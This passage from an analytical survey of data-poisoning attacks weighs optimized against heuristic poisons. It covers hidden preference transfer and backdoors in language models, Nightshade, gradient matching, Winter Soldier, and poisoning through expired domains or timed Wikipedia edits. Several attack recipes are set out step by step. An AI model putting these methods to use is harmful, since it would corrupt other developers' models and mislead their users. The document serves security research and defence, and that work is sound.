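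Those percentages use whichever learning rate transmitted the preference best. A victim would more likely choose the rate that gives the model the best predictions on held-out data. At that rate, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but those for owls and dogs barely did. The poison budget in these experiments is also far larger than in Narcissus, because the teacher's lists make up the student's entire fine-tuning set.

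### Shared features and private ones

Unlike the poison carried by numbers, a text variant called phantom transfer passes between model families. The teacher answers ordinary instructions while it holds a preference, for example for Catholicism, and filters remove every answer that refers to it. Feng, Springer and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence", which likely explains the transfer. After they regenerated the data and filtered it more strictly, students at the smallest rank named Catholicism about half as often. The comparison rests on a single run, but it fits the cross-family results. Most language models connect "reverence" with religion, whereas a connection between cats and some pattern of numbers may exist in only one of them. Nobody optimizes either kind of poison, so optimization can't explain this difference.

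Feature collision and Narcissus differ in the same way, although both use a surrogate's gradients to adjust pixels. Feature collision makes the surrogate represent a harmless bag as it would a suitcase, a mistake that a more accurate network tends not to make. Narcissus strengthens the features that identify birds in photos, which a more accurate network should detect at least as well. Zeng and colleagues saw a sign of this when they tried a defence that reconstructs triggers and trains the network to ignore them. Before the defence had fully removed the Narcissus trigger, it began to reconstruct patterns that looked like real objects in the training data, and the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell.

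An attacker therefore needs to know the victim's model only if the poison works through features peculiar to that model. The attacker can test for this without seeing the victim's model, by trying the poison on several networks with different architectures, starting values and training data. Computing the poison on such a group favours features that the networks share, which is presumably why Souri and colleagues did better on unfamiliar architectures with a mixed ensemble than with a single surrogate.

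The test covers only the model's architecture, its parameters and some of the training details. A poison that every network responds to can still fail if the attacker has the wrong photo of the target, the victim labels the data itself, or ordinary augmentation disrupts the trigger, as may have happened to the patch of Turner and colleagues.

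## What knowledge of the victim buys the attacker

A yellow sticker works as a trigger on almost any network that can detect it, and a planted falsehood works without a surrogate. An attacker who still trains a surrogate, guesses an architecture and adjusts pixels by gradient must expect some benefit from the extra work. Each optimized poison might do more damage, so that the attacker needs fewer of them. Optimized poisons might also be harder to find, or let the attacker control the model's output on an input that carries no trigger, such as a photo of an ordinary suitcase. Few papers have tested optimized and heuristic poisons on the same victim, and the results differ a good deal between images and text.

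### Effect per poison

Muñoz-González and colleagues found that optimized poisons reduce overall accuracy much more than randomly switched labels do. But random switching is a weak baseline, and an attacker can follow a better rule without solving the bilevel problem. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) tried such a rule on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. They put each poison where one class is densest and gave it the other class's label.

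Suppose the victim is learning to tell handwritten fours from zeros. The attacker has $n$ fours of their own, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, picks a random subset $S$, and blends the images in it into one:

$$x_p=\sum_{j\in S}\beta_j\,x_j$$

They then adjust the weights $\beta_j$ by gradient ascent to maximize

$$P(x_p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_p-x_i\|^2}{h}\right)$$

Each four adds nearly 1 to the sum if it is close to the blend and nearly 0 if it is far from it. The constant $h$, the average distance between two fours, sets what counts as close, so $P$ is high where fours are densely packed. The attacker labels the finished blend "zero" and starts again with a new subset.

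In the paper's two-dimensional example, the bilevel solution places its poisons well away from the dense region. The heuristic rule still works because a flat boundary can't separate points in the middle of a class from the points around them. The classifier must either misclassify the poisons or shift its boundary and misclassify real fours.

With up to a fifth of the training set poisoned, the rule lowered accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and sometimes more when the victim's training put little penalty on large weights. It was also far quicker, taking about 11 seconds to make 100 poisoned digits, while the bilevel attacks took two to eight minutes. For 75 poisons against logistic regression on CIFAR-10, it took under 9 seconds, while the bilevel attack took from nearly two hours to nearly five.

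The bilevel attacker in these tests knew the victim's model and training set, but that knowledge helped little or not at all. The rule doesn't use the victim's model or training set. It does need similar data, and here the attacker had more than the victim, with 1,000 digits to the victim's 400 and 500 photos to the victim's 300, all from the same collections. It also needs a small optimization over 15 to 30 blending weights. These poisons are therefore borderline heuristic, because the attacker uses gradients but computes them through a density formula rather than a classifier.

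The attacker must still know, or correctly assume, that the victim's model is linear. A deep network could bend its decision boundary around a cluster of poisons without affecting the rest of the class. Cinà and colleagues leave such models to future work.

Optimization helped much more clearly in an attack on models that generate images from text. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack designed to make models such as Stable Diffusion draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. The researchers intend it for artists who want to deter AI companies from scraping their work. In the unoptimized version, the attacker pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs.

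Even when a model learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, poisons aimed at dogs only have to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs and similar animals. In one popular collection of 600 million pictures, more than 92% of nouns each appear in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the pictures.

Shan and colleagues attacked 121 concepts and measured how often a classifier failed to recognize the requested concept in the generated pictures. The failure rate was below 8% for clean models. For a model trained from scratch on a million pairs, it was 77% with 500 mismatched pairs and 92% with 1,000. Three pretrained models that the victim updated on 100,000 new pairs were a little harder to poison, with a failure rate of 85% at 750 mismatched pairs. Optimized pairs reached 70 to 80% with 50 pairs and over 84% with 200, on all four models.

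The optimized version, called Nightshade like the paper, has three steps:

1. The attacker ranks real captions by how closely a text encoder associates them with "dog", and samples from the 5,000 best.
2. They have a public model generate "a photo of a cat" many times, which gives very typical cats.
3. They take the real dog photo that belongs to each caption and adjust its pixels until the model's internal features resemble those of a generated cat, while keeping the visible change small.

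Only the last step uses gradients on pixels, and it probably isn't why the poisons are so potent. Shan and colleagues attribute the potency to consistency. The poisons all push the model in the same direction, while clean pictures and captions vary so much that their effects on training partly cancel. When they used Glaze, an earlier tool that also shifts a picture's features by small pixel changes, they needed 800 poisons, about as many as with plain mismatched pairs.

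An attacker might therefore get most of the saving by pairing typical generated images of cats with simple captions about dogs, without using gradients or guessing anything about the victim. *Nightshade* describes this halfway version but rejects it because the mismatch is easy to spot. It reports no success rate for this version, so the source of the saving remains unsettled.

The main Nightshade figures also assume that the attacker holds a clean copy of the victim's own model, but the attack usually worked with a different one. With 200 poisons, success averaged 91% when the surrogate matched the victim and 83% when it was one of the other three models. The worst pairing still gave 72%. On the model trained from scratch, 200 poisons made with a different surrogate succeeded 87 to 90% of the time, more often than 500 mismatched image-caption pairs did. Gradient matching lost far more when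 its attacker guessed the wrong image classifier.

Attackers are still hampered if they don't know how much clean data the victim has about the target concept. The number of optimized poisons needed for 90% success grew in proportion to that data, at roughly 2% of it on average, so an attacker who doesn't know how many dog pictures the victim has can't tell whether 50 poisons are enough. This fits the expectation that, without a rare trigger, success depends on the poisons' share of the material on their topic.

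### Concealment in images

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by whether the victim removes suspicious examples before training, limits their effect during training, or examines the finished model. Disguising the poisoned examples helps the attacker mainly against the first group.

A wrong label contradicts the picture it belongs to. Anyone at the airport who opens the clerk's photo can see a suspicious bag filed under "safe". Software can look for the same contradiction with a nearest-neighbour check. The victim runs every photo through a trained network, finds, for example, the 20 photos with the most similar features to each one, and discards any photo whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours. The neighbours of the clerk's bag would be other suspicious bags, nearly all labelled "inspect". Geiping and colleagues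 consider switched labels easy to detect with checks of this kind.

That seems right for a single wrong label but less certain for a backdoor. Fifty bags with the same yellow sticker, all labelled "safe", could well be one another's nearest neighbours, and the check would then pass every one. The victim could compare each photo with 200 neighbours instead of 20, so that the clean bags outnumber the poisons, but would have to guess how many poisons there are.

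Some optimized poisons fail the same check. A feature-collision poison, for example, is a harmless bag whose features resemble those of a suspicious one. If the two bags also have similar features on the network the victim uses for checking, the poison's neighbours will be labelled suspicious rather than harmless.

Poisons made by gradient matching are harder to detect. Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons' features in a victim network were spread among those of the clean photos of their own class. When they used a filter to discard 500 unusual-looking photos, it removed 248 poisons on average, while a random choice would have removed 200. Discarding 1,000 photos removed 467 poisons, compared with 400 at random.

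Those numbers come from a test that was hard for the filter. The attacker poisoned 2,000 photos, or 4% of CIFAR-10, all from one class of 5,000. Poisons that make up 40% of a class are hardly outliers, whatever their features look like. A test with 1% of the photos poisoned would have shown more about whether the disguise itself works.

A victim can also defend against poisons without finding them. Adding enough noise to the gradients to keep gradient matching's success rate below 15% lowered the victim's accuracy by more than 20 points. Such noise is one part of a method called differential privacy, which also shrinks large gradients. The full method shrinks each photo's gradient separately, but Geiping and colleagues shrank the combined gradient of each batch. Shrinking each photo's gradient would limit a single poison more directly, so the trade-off between protection and accuracy might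 be different for the full method.

*Nightshade* offers the most direct comparison of how well the two kinds of poison evade detection. It tests a filter that developers also use for ordinary data cleaning, which scores how well each caption fits its picture. When set to wrongly discard one clean pair in ten, the filter caught 89% of the mismatched pairs and 47% of the optimized ones.

These rates make a large difference to how many poisons the attacker must supply. If the poisons that get through are as potent as the others, dividing the number needed by the share that the filter misses gives the number to submit:

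| | Mismatched pairs | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons needed for about 85% success on pretrained models | 750 | 200 |
| Share that the filter catches | 89% | 47% |
| Poisons to submit when the victim filters | about 6,800 | about 380 |

The optimized attack needs about a quarter as many poisons as the heuristic attack without the filter, and about an eighteenth as many with it. So for images, hiding poisons from the filter can help the attacker more than making each poison more potent.

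Shan and colleagues suggest that the disguise works because the changed pixels alter the features of image generators but hardly affect those of models that match pictures with captions, since the two kinds of model learn different tasks. The generator processes the picture as a cat, while the caption-matching filter still classifies it as a dog, which matches the caption. The attacker thus needs the poison to transfer to the victim's model but not to the victim's filter. A victim who built a filter on features closer to the generator's might catch many more poisoned pictures.

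Disguised poisons can also survive when the victim has a model write new captions, a defense that would remove undisguised mismatched pairs. For Nightshade's pictures, the captioning model often wrote "dog" or something related, which restored the pairing the attacker wanted. Attack success fell by less than 6%. Discarding examples with unusually high training loss worked no better. It removed 47% of the optimized pairs, but the remaining 159 of 300 were still more than enough for the attack.

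### Concealment in text

Developers of language models discard most of the data they collect, largely for reasons unrelated to attacks. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that text extraction and filters for faults such as repetition and spam phrases cut the pool of web documents by 84.6%. Deduplication then removed 75% of the rest, leaving about 4% of the original pool. An attacker who posts the same text on 250 websites would probably have one copy left after these steps, or none.

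An attacker can get around deduplication by making the poisoned documents different from one another. Graf and colleagues put web pages with planted comments through filters from the same project and found that removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each page was different. *Olmo 3* also describes removing passages repeated across otherwise different documents, so the attacker would have to vary the comments too, which a language model can do in minutes.

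For text, optimization has so far made poisons easier to detect. The clearest example is *Winter Soldier*, which adapts gradient matching to language models. Its "attacker" is someone who publishes a dataset and wants to find out later whether a company trained on it. They choose a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a short random response, then optimize other texts so that their gradient points in the same direction as the secret's. They publish only those texts, so the prompt and its response never appear together in the training data, yet the model learns to connect them.

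The attack in *Winter Soldier* requires a surrogate language model with the victim's tokenizer and architecture, trained on clean text in a similar set-up. The surrogates had trained on at least 20 billion tokens, and the victims started from different random weights. The surrogate didn't have to be the same size as the victim. Against a victim with 135 million parameters, success increased as the surrogate grew from 135 million to 360 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The reported probabilities correspond to one, two and three correct tokens out of four, so the trend rests on very few observations. All the models shared one tokenizer, and *Winter Soldier* doesn't claim that the poisons would work with another.

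The attack clearly has an effect. A response token counted as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. For a random token from a vocabulary of 49,136, this happens by chance about once in 2,500 tries, and four hits out of four have a probability of

$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^{4}\approx 3\times10^{-14}$$

The paper reports values about this small when poisons make up 0.003% of the training tokens. But planting the secret prompt and response directly in the data worked even better. The optimized poisons help only if the company blocks its model from repeating training text word for word. That block doesn't stop them because the secret never appears in the training text.

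The optimized texts are also incoherent, and when the researchers ran a standard quality classifier on them, it rated every one as low quality. Although optimization hid what the poisons teach, it made the texts easy to detect. An attacker who has a surrogate of this kind would still lose every poison to a filter that developers may already use for other reasons.

Plain text can also be conspicuous. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran texts that people publish to sabotage AI training through two public data pipelines. Nepenthes is a tool that traps web crawlers in endless generated pages, and between 2.0% and 6.7% of its text survived. Another collection, Poison Fountain, resembles technical documentation. The rule that removed it also removed genuine documentation, so its format triggered the removal, not anything malicious. The low survival rate for Nepenthes is also a less serious failure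 than it sounds if only 4% of ordinary web documents survive a pipeline such as Olmo's, although the pipelines differ too much for a close comparison.

Fluent poisons did much better in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, which also tested documents from two attacks in the research literature, TrojanPuzzle and SUDO. One set of common rules, which check length, symbols and frequent words, accepted the poisoned documents more often than the clean originals. The rules favour long, fluent text, and the poisoning had lengthened short documents or replaced brief refusals with full answers.

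Training loss also fails to identify poisons that show behaviour the model already has. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the poisons were refusals, which any safety-trained assistant has learned to write. The researchers mixed them into 10,000 fine-tuning examples at a rate of 1%. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisons, no better than discarding half at random.

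*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that attackers can hide poisoned text without using gradients. Its heuristic poisons are a teacher model's answers to ordinary instructions, which pass on the teacher's hidden preference even after filters have removed every mention of it.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences under conditions that favoured the defender. None consistently stopped the attack, although similar ones worked against more conventional poisons. One filter was a language model given a full description of the attack and its target, and another defence rewrote every answer in new words. A classifier trained on the poisons themselves identified which of five datasets an example came from about 30% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

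However, each hidden poison is weak on its own. By default, every example in the fine-tuning set was a poison. When Draganov and colleagues added clean examples, success depended on the share of poisons, so 2,000 poisons with 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. A few hundred poisons in a large dataset would presumably do nothing. The disguise may also be imperfect, since stricter filtering by Feng, Springer and colleagues roughly halved the effect in one test.

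Researchers have not yet shown a poison that both evades filters and works in small numbers. The poisons that evade nearly every filter must make up much of a dataset, while attacks that need only hundreds of documents use gibberish of the sort that filters remove. Fluent documents that state a false claim or a rule should pass most filters, but the experiments that planted them successfully used far more than a few hundred. Nothing so far suggests that knowing the victim's model would help an attacker hide poisoned text.

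### Control over an input without a trigger

A targeted attacker doesn't have to alter the input, which helps someone whose suitcase will pass a camera where a guard might notice any change to it. A clerk who files one training photo under the wrong label gets the same advantage without optimization, so optimization matters only for an attacker who has to leave the labels correct.

Attacking without a trigger takes more poisons, because the attacker must choose each target beforehand and divide the poisons among them. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10 to get 16 unrelated photos misclassified, they succeeded 18% of the time, or with about three photos for 2,000 poisons. In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, 25 mislabelled photos with the *BadNets* patch were enough to get 88% of all photos carrying the patch misclassified. Only the second attacker chose the labels, so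 the difference also reflects the advantage of controlling labels.

With generative models, an attacker can get untriggered control without that trade-off. Users normally ask about subjects like dogs or batteries, and mismatched pairs or false documents about those subjects can affect the answer. Keeping the effect narrow is harder. Shan and colleagues found that 200 optimized poisons aimed at a single concept also succeeded 94% of the time on the most closely related concepts, such as "puppy" for "dog", and 36% of the time on more distantly related ones. The rate for unrelated concepts was about 5%, no worse than in a clean model. This spread helps an attacker who wants to ruin pictures of dogs, but it also gives the victim more chances to notice.

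The one remaining goal for which heuristic poisons can't readily replace optimized ones is making a victim who labels its own data misclassify a particular unmarked photo. The closest heuristic blends a visible copy of the target into correctly labelled photos, but Geiping and colleagues count such watermarks, like switched labels, among the easily detected poisons.

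## The case that low-knowledge poisons are the more practical threat

Optimization can reduce the number of poisons an attacker needs and, for images, hide them from filters, but real attackers may not go to that trouble. Here, an attack counts as practical if someone who wants to harm the victim could and would carry it out.

A practical attack isn't necessarily very harmful. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, define a company's exposure to an attack as its probability multiplied by the cost of its consequences. Practicality affects only the probability. A hypothetical attack with a one-in-ten chance of happening and a cost of $100,000 creates the same $10,000 exposure as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance and a cost of $10 million. A company therefore can't ignore optimized poisons just because few attackers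 would use them.

The case for calling low-knowledge poisons the more practical threat has four premises:

1. Attackers rarely know the victim's model and training details.
2. Attackers can place data in the sets that victims train on.
3. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works.
4. The known cases of poisoning used simple methods that needed little knowledge.

If all four hold, most real attackers lack what they need for an attack like feature collision, but they can get a handmade poison into the training data and have no reason to try anything harder.

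### What outsiders can see of a company's model

Attack papers usually just stipulate what the attacker knows. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in industry about what outsiders can access. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work directly with AI models or their data completed an anonymous questionnaire. About half had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28% at companies with more than 1,000. The questions covered who can access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs, and how much of the data came from public sources.

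Of the participants, 75.5% said that outsiders had no access to their model, and 7.7% said it was public. For training data, the figures were 71.6% and 6.6%. More participants, about half, let outsiders see their model's outputs. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but nothing else, and only 1.8% gave access to everything.

A white-box attacker from outside the company therefore looks rare. But the survey measured access, and an attacker can know things about a model without access to it. A company may keep its network on its own servers but use a common architecture, or describe the architecture in a blog post. Grosse and colleagues list training data, test data, parameters and outputs among the things attacks require, but not the architecture or the training details. An attacker can guess some of those fairly safely, such as the use of ordinary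 crops and flips. The survey answers are also self-reported, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that participants could only report the channels they knew about.

### Public checkpoints as surrogates

A more serious problem for the premise is that many victims don't build their own models. In the survey, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tune a third party's model, while 24.3% said they use no third-party models. Developers of open-weight models publish their checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters, for anyone to download. When the victim starts from a public model, an attacker can download the same checkpoint.

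The right checkpoint can be worth a great deal. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's frozen network and 8.5% when the attacker had a different one. An attacker with an even chance of picking the right network could expect to succeed about 47% of the time:

$$0.5\times 85\%+0.5\times 8.5\%\approx 47\%$$

With a one-in-five chance, the figure would be about 24%. Guessing right may not be hard, since developers tend to build on a few popular models and some name the one they use.

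An attacker who has the checkpoint knows where the victim's training starts, but not where it ends. Retraining every layer moves the model away from the downloaded parameters, which was enough to defeat a single feature-collision poison. Some of the third-party models in the survey may also come from vendors who keep the parameters private. And success against a laboratory copy may not carry over to deployed systems. Papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries for attacks that alter the inputs of trained image classifiers, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that these attacks did less well against real cloud services. Those attacks don't poison training data, but the result is consistent with the limited success of Geiping and colleagues against Google's service.

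Public checkpoints also allow attacks by someone who knows everything about the model but nothing about the victims. Grosse and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons a model that others later fine-tune doesn't have to alter the victims' own data. One of the attackers in *BadNets* works this way. About half of the companies in the survey could in principle be exposed to this kind of attack.

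The premise is therefore sound for victims who train their own networks from scratch, but weaker for the many who start with someone else's. An attacker who doesn't know the model can also still use some optimized poisons, since Narcissus triggers worked on networks quite unlike the surrogate.

### Placing data in the training set

The survey's figure for closed training data both supports and weakens this case. If outsiders can't see the data at 71.6% of companies, attackers there lack one useful piece of knowledge, but they also can't add anything to the data directly.

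Attackers may still be able to reach the data before the company collects it. Among participants whose training data was closed, 47.1% used nothing from public sources. At least 42% used some public data, and 17.4% got more than half of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues compared their results with a survey of 16 poisoning papers, 13 of which altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few participants took a share in that range from public sources. Even where the public share is large, an attacker would control only a small part of it, so attacks that need a tenth of the data look implausible almost everywhere.

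In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker could be sure of getting even a small amount of poisoned data into a training set. Earlier papers had mostly assumed that the attacker could alter the dataset. Carlini and colleagues found two weaknesses in how people share large datasets.

Many image collections are too big, or too restricted by copyright, for their makers to distribute. The makers instead publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the pictures themselves. A picture may have changed by then. If the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone, including a poisoner, can buy the name and serve different pictures from the same addresses.

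Carlini and colleagues examined ten such collections. The share of pictures on expired domains grew with age, from about 0.3% in a 2022 collection of more than two billion pictures to 6.5% in a set of faces from 2010. Not every expired domain was for sale, but an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any one of the ten collections for $60 a year, or about 40,000 pictures in a collection of 400 million. They bought a few of the domains, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded the collections. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

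This attacker controls the pictures but can't change the captions, the reverse of the case where staff label pictures that outsiders submit. This limit matters little, because the attacker can look for addresses whose captions already name the class they want and put the target picture there, creating a mislabelled pair. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of a collection of about 400 million pictures. With 1,000 poisons, or 0.00025% of the collection, the trained model gave the target picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. That figure comes from a single model and ten classes, so it is only a rough guide.

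The other weakness is in the Wikipedia snapshots that people normally use to train on its text, which Wikimedia produces twice a month. Volunteers undo much of the vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in the snapshot for good. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have used the predictable timing to get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. In the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%.

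They made no edits, and they expect that blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker far below those figures. But if a few hundred documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor, an attacker wouldn't need to come close to them. Even the full 6.5% would be a small part of a large corpus. Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile, so an attacker who replaced the whole text of 6.5% of its articles would have controlled about 0.1% of the Pile.

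### What has been fixed

Carlini and colleagues reported both problems to the people who maintain the data. Six of the ten image collections now publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The most popular download program can check the hashes and discard pictures that don't match, which protects users from swapped pictures if they turn the check on.

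However, the check also rejects pictures that have changed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example because a website had resized or recompressed them. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving pictures to prevent an attack that might never happen. Three collections published after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

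Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia process articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day to include moderators' corrections. They estimate that editors undo 50% of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. They say they notified Wikipedia, but don't report that it changed its procedure.

Neither remedy helps with general web crawls, where there is no trusted original to compare a page with. An attacker who posts their own pages only needs a crawler to visit and the pages to survive filtering, and doesn't need an expired domain or good timing. Filters discard most of what crawlers collect, but the attacker can post many pages and make them read like ordinary text.

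### Knowledge of the pipeline

These attackers don't need to know the model, but they do need to know how the victim collects data, so it would be misleading to call them ignorant. A lapsed domain is useful only if it is on the list that the victim downloads, and a well-timed edit is useful only if the victim uses the snapshot that contains it.

This kind of knowledge is often easier to get, though. Carlini and colleagues assume a "relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary" with no inside information, only the list of addresses that the makers of the collection publish. Wikimedia also publishes the progress of its snapshots, whereas nobody publishes the random starting values of a network that a company will train next year. But when a company collects its own data, the pipeline may be as secret as the model.

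Anyone with a public list of addresses can download most of the clean training data, which Sleeper Agent and *MetaPoison* both need, and train a surrogate on it. An attacker could therefore compute good optimized poisons for the same collections that are easiest to poison, and can serve an optimized picture from an expired domain as easily as a mislabelled one.

Heuristic poisons have an advantage because nobody inspects the data after attackers place it. The ability to place data doesn't favour them by itself. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks on uncurated datasets don't have to be stealthy in the way earlier attacks did. If no human will inspect the poisons, an attacker can use plain mislabelled pairs and needs no surrogate model to disguise them.

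### The cheapest method that works

Whether an attacker would choose a heuristic poison depends partly on what it saves. It mainly saves expertise and time, and it avoids the risk that the poisons fail because the surrogate was wrong. The saving in computing power is smaller, since gradient matching took under four GPU-hours to poison ImageNet. At a few dollars an hour for rented hardware, that costs less than the 60 dollars for the domains.

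*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that economic considerations like these govern real attacks and that researchers neglect them. The team, which includes people from Meta, Norton and a machine-learning security company, reviewed all 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 27% didn't mention costs, and only 20% included experiments on real systems.

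Their best-known evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed about half of them, stopping once they had found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping images (20). Some pages had no logo. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and the pages showed no sign that the attackers had computed gradients.

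However, the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would exclude any page that an attacker had optimized well enough to get a confident verdict of "harmless." The study shows that simple tricks are common and often good enough to cause trouble, but it can't show that nobody uses anything else. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they could be certain how an attacker made a page only by asking the attacker.

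They also analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winners, a team of two, sent only 320 queries to the detectors but submitted their last solution on day 42. A single person came third, finishing in 12 days with 608 queries, and the fourth-placed team used nearly 10,000 automated queries. Which entry took the least effort depends on whether one counts queries or people's time. The winners had first planned to build copies of the detectors to use as surrogates. When the leaderboard showed that a rival had needed only a few hundred queries, they dropped the plan and relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. This is an example of attackers choosing a method by the resources it requires, though the contest's rules had set how much each query counted.

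Another reason for attackers not to bother with gradients is that the model is only one part of a real system. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, which look for automation, then fake or stolen accounts, then suspicious behaviour, and finally forbidden content. A spammer with a perfect copy of the content classifier would still have to get past the other three layers, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Similarly, someone who poisons web data has to get it through crawlers, duplicate removal and quality filters, and a surrogate of the final model wouldn't help with any of these.

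Nearly all of this evidence is about evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a model that is already running. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, also reports that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients. It too concerns evasion, and it cites other work by Apruzzese for this claim, so it adds little independent support.

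Poisoners get slower feedback than evaders, which weakens the analogy between the two. A phisher can put up a page, see whether browsers block it, and try another an hour later, so guessing is practical. A poisoner has to commit before the victim trains, may wait months for the result, and may never find out what went wrong. The poisoner can test the attack beforehand only on a surrogate model, so a surrogate is more useful to a poisoner than to a phisher. A heuristic poison that works on nearly every model makes this test unnecessary, but the attacker needs reason to believe the poison works that broadly. Published experiments now provide that reason for some backdoors.

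An attacker who avoids gradients may still need a model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker who computes no gradients runs much the same search, trying random changes and keeping the best. That search needs a model to score the candidates, so a poisoner who worked this way would depend on a surrogate and would still be making optimized poisons.

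Optimized poisoning also becomes easier once someone has built the tools. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks, not the optimization. About half of the 88 papers came with public source code, and coding assistants have presumably made the rest easier to reproduce than in 2022. If good software for optimized poisons became as easy to use as a photo filter, attackers who prefer easy methods would no longer have that reason to avoid them.

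### Tay, the Pravda network and deliberate sabotage

The few public incidents that people describe as poisoning are hard to use as evidence, because it is often unclear whether anyone poisoned the training data. A model can produce an attacker's text because it learned from that text in training, but it can also do so without poisoned training data, by looking the text up or by following a user's instruction to repeat it.

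Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Raff and colleagues describe Tay as a chatbot that learned on the fly and that Twitter users poisoned. By that account, Tay fits the argument well, because the users had no surrogate and didn't need to know how it worked. But at least some of the offensive posts came from users asking Tay to repeat what they typed, which requires no training. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, and didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to separate what Tay had learned from what it had merely repeated. People who knew little about the model clearly manipulated Tay, but it is uncertain whether they did so by poisoning its training data.

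(Raff and colleagues mention a second incident alongside Tay, in which Google's image classifier labelled two Black people as gorillas. They call that an attack too, but it was an ordinary error that a user discovered. Lists of incidents need checking case by case.)

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish propaganda in bulk and in many languages. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that popular chatbots repeated false claims from the network and that several cited its articles as sources. The citations suggest that those chatbots found the articles through a web search while answering, not through training. Publishing false text in bulk is how someone would carry out content injection, and crawlers may well have collected the same pages for training. But if search alone would explain why a chatbot repeated a claim,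 the repetition doesn't show that training was responsible. Testing the same model with search turned off would give better evidence, though the claim might still have come from other sites that made it independently.

People have also openly set out to corrupt training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran text from two such efforts, Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, through data filters. These are real poisoning attempts, made without a surrogate model by people who don't know which models will train on the text, so they fit the premise better than Tay does. The tests measured how much of the text got past the filters, not how it affected a model, so they don't show that the poisoning worked.

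Nightshade is evidence against this view. Its developers have released it as a free program, so artists can add optimized changes to their pictures before posting them. Many of these artists would object to the word "attacker", but they are deliberately poisoning data. They don't need to understand gradients or choose a surrogate, because the software handles both. Outside the laboratory, then, people use optimized poisons as well as heuristic ones, and the optimized ones spread as the remark from Sophos would suggest, after someone had built a tool.

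Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison image collections by searching for websites that had changed both their owners and their pictures. In a collection of 3.3 million pictures, they found one such website, which belonged to a speculator who had replaced every picture with an advertisement. In a collection of 400 million, they found none among the few thousand websites they checked by hand. They concluded that they had no evidence of an attack, even though the weakness had existed for years and was easy to exploit.

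That finding is awkward for the whole argument because it suggests that both kinds of poison were rare even where they would have been easiest to plant. Low-knowledge poisons may be "more practical" only in the sense that they are less rare than optimized ones. However, Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey of their own in which practitioners reported cases of poisoning in industry, so the public list of incidents is probably incomplete.

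### Attacks missing from the record

The record would look much the same if some attackers had used optimized poisons without being caught. Xu and colleagues observe that targeted attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data. The victim's accuracy stays normal, except for a wrong answer on one input that nobody else may ever check. Tay's failure, by contrast, was public on Twitter.

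Even the search for bought-up domains could have missed optimized poisons. For the smaller collection, Carlini and colleagues had the original files and could detect any change. For the larger one, they had only the pictures' embeddings, and they counted a picture as modified if its new embedding differed noticeably from the old one. Changes as faint as those used in optimized poisons could have stayed below that threshold.

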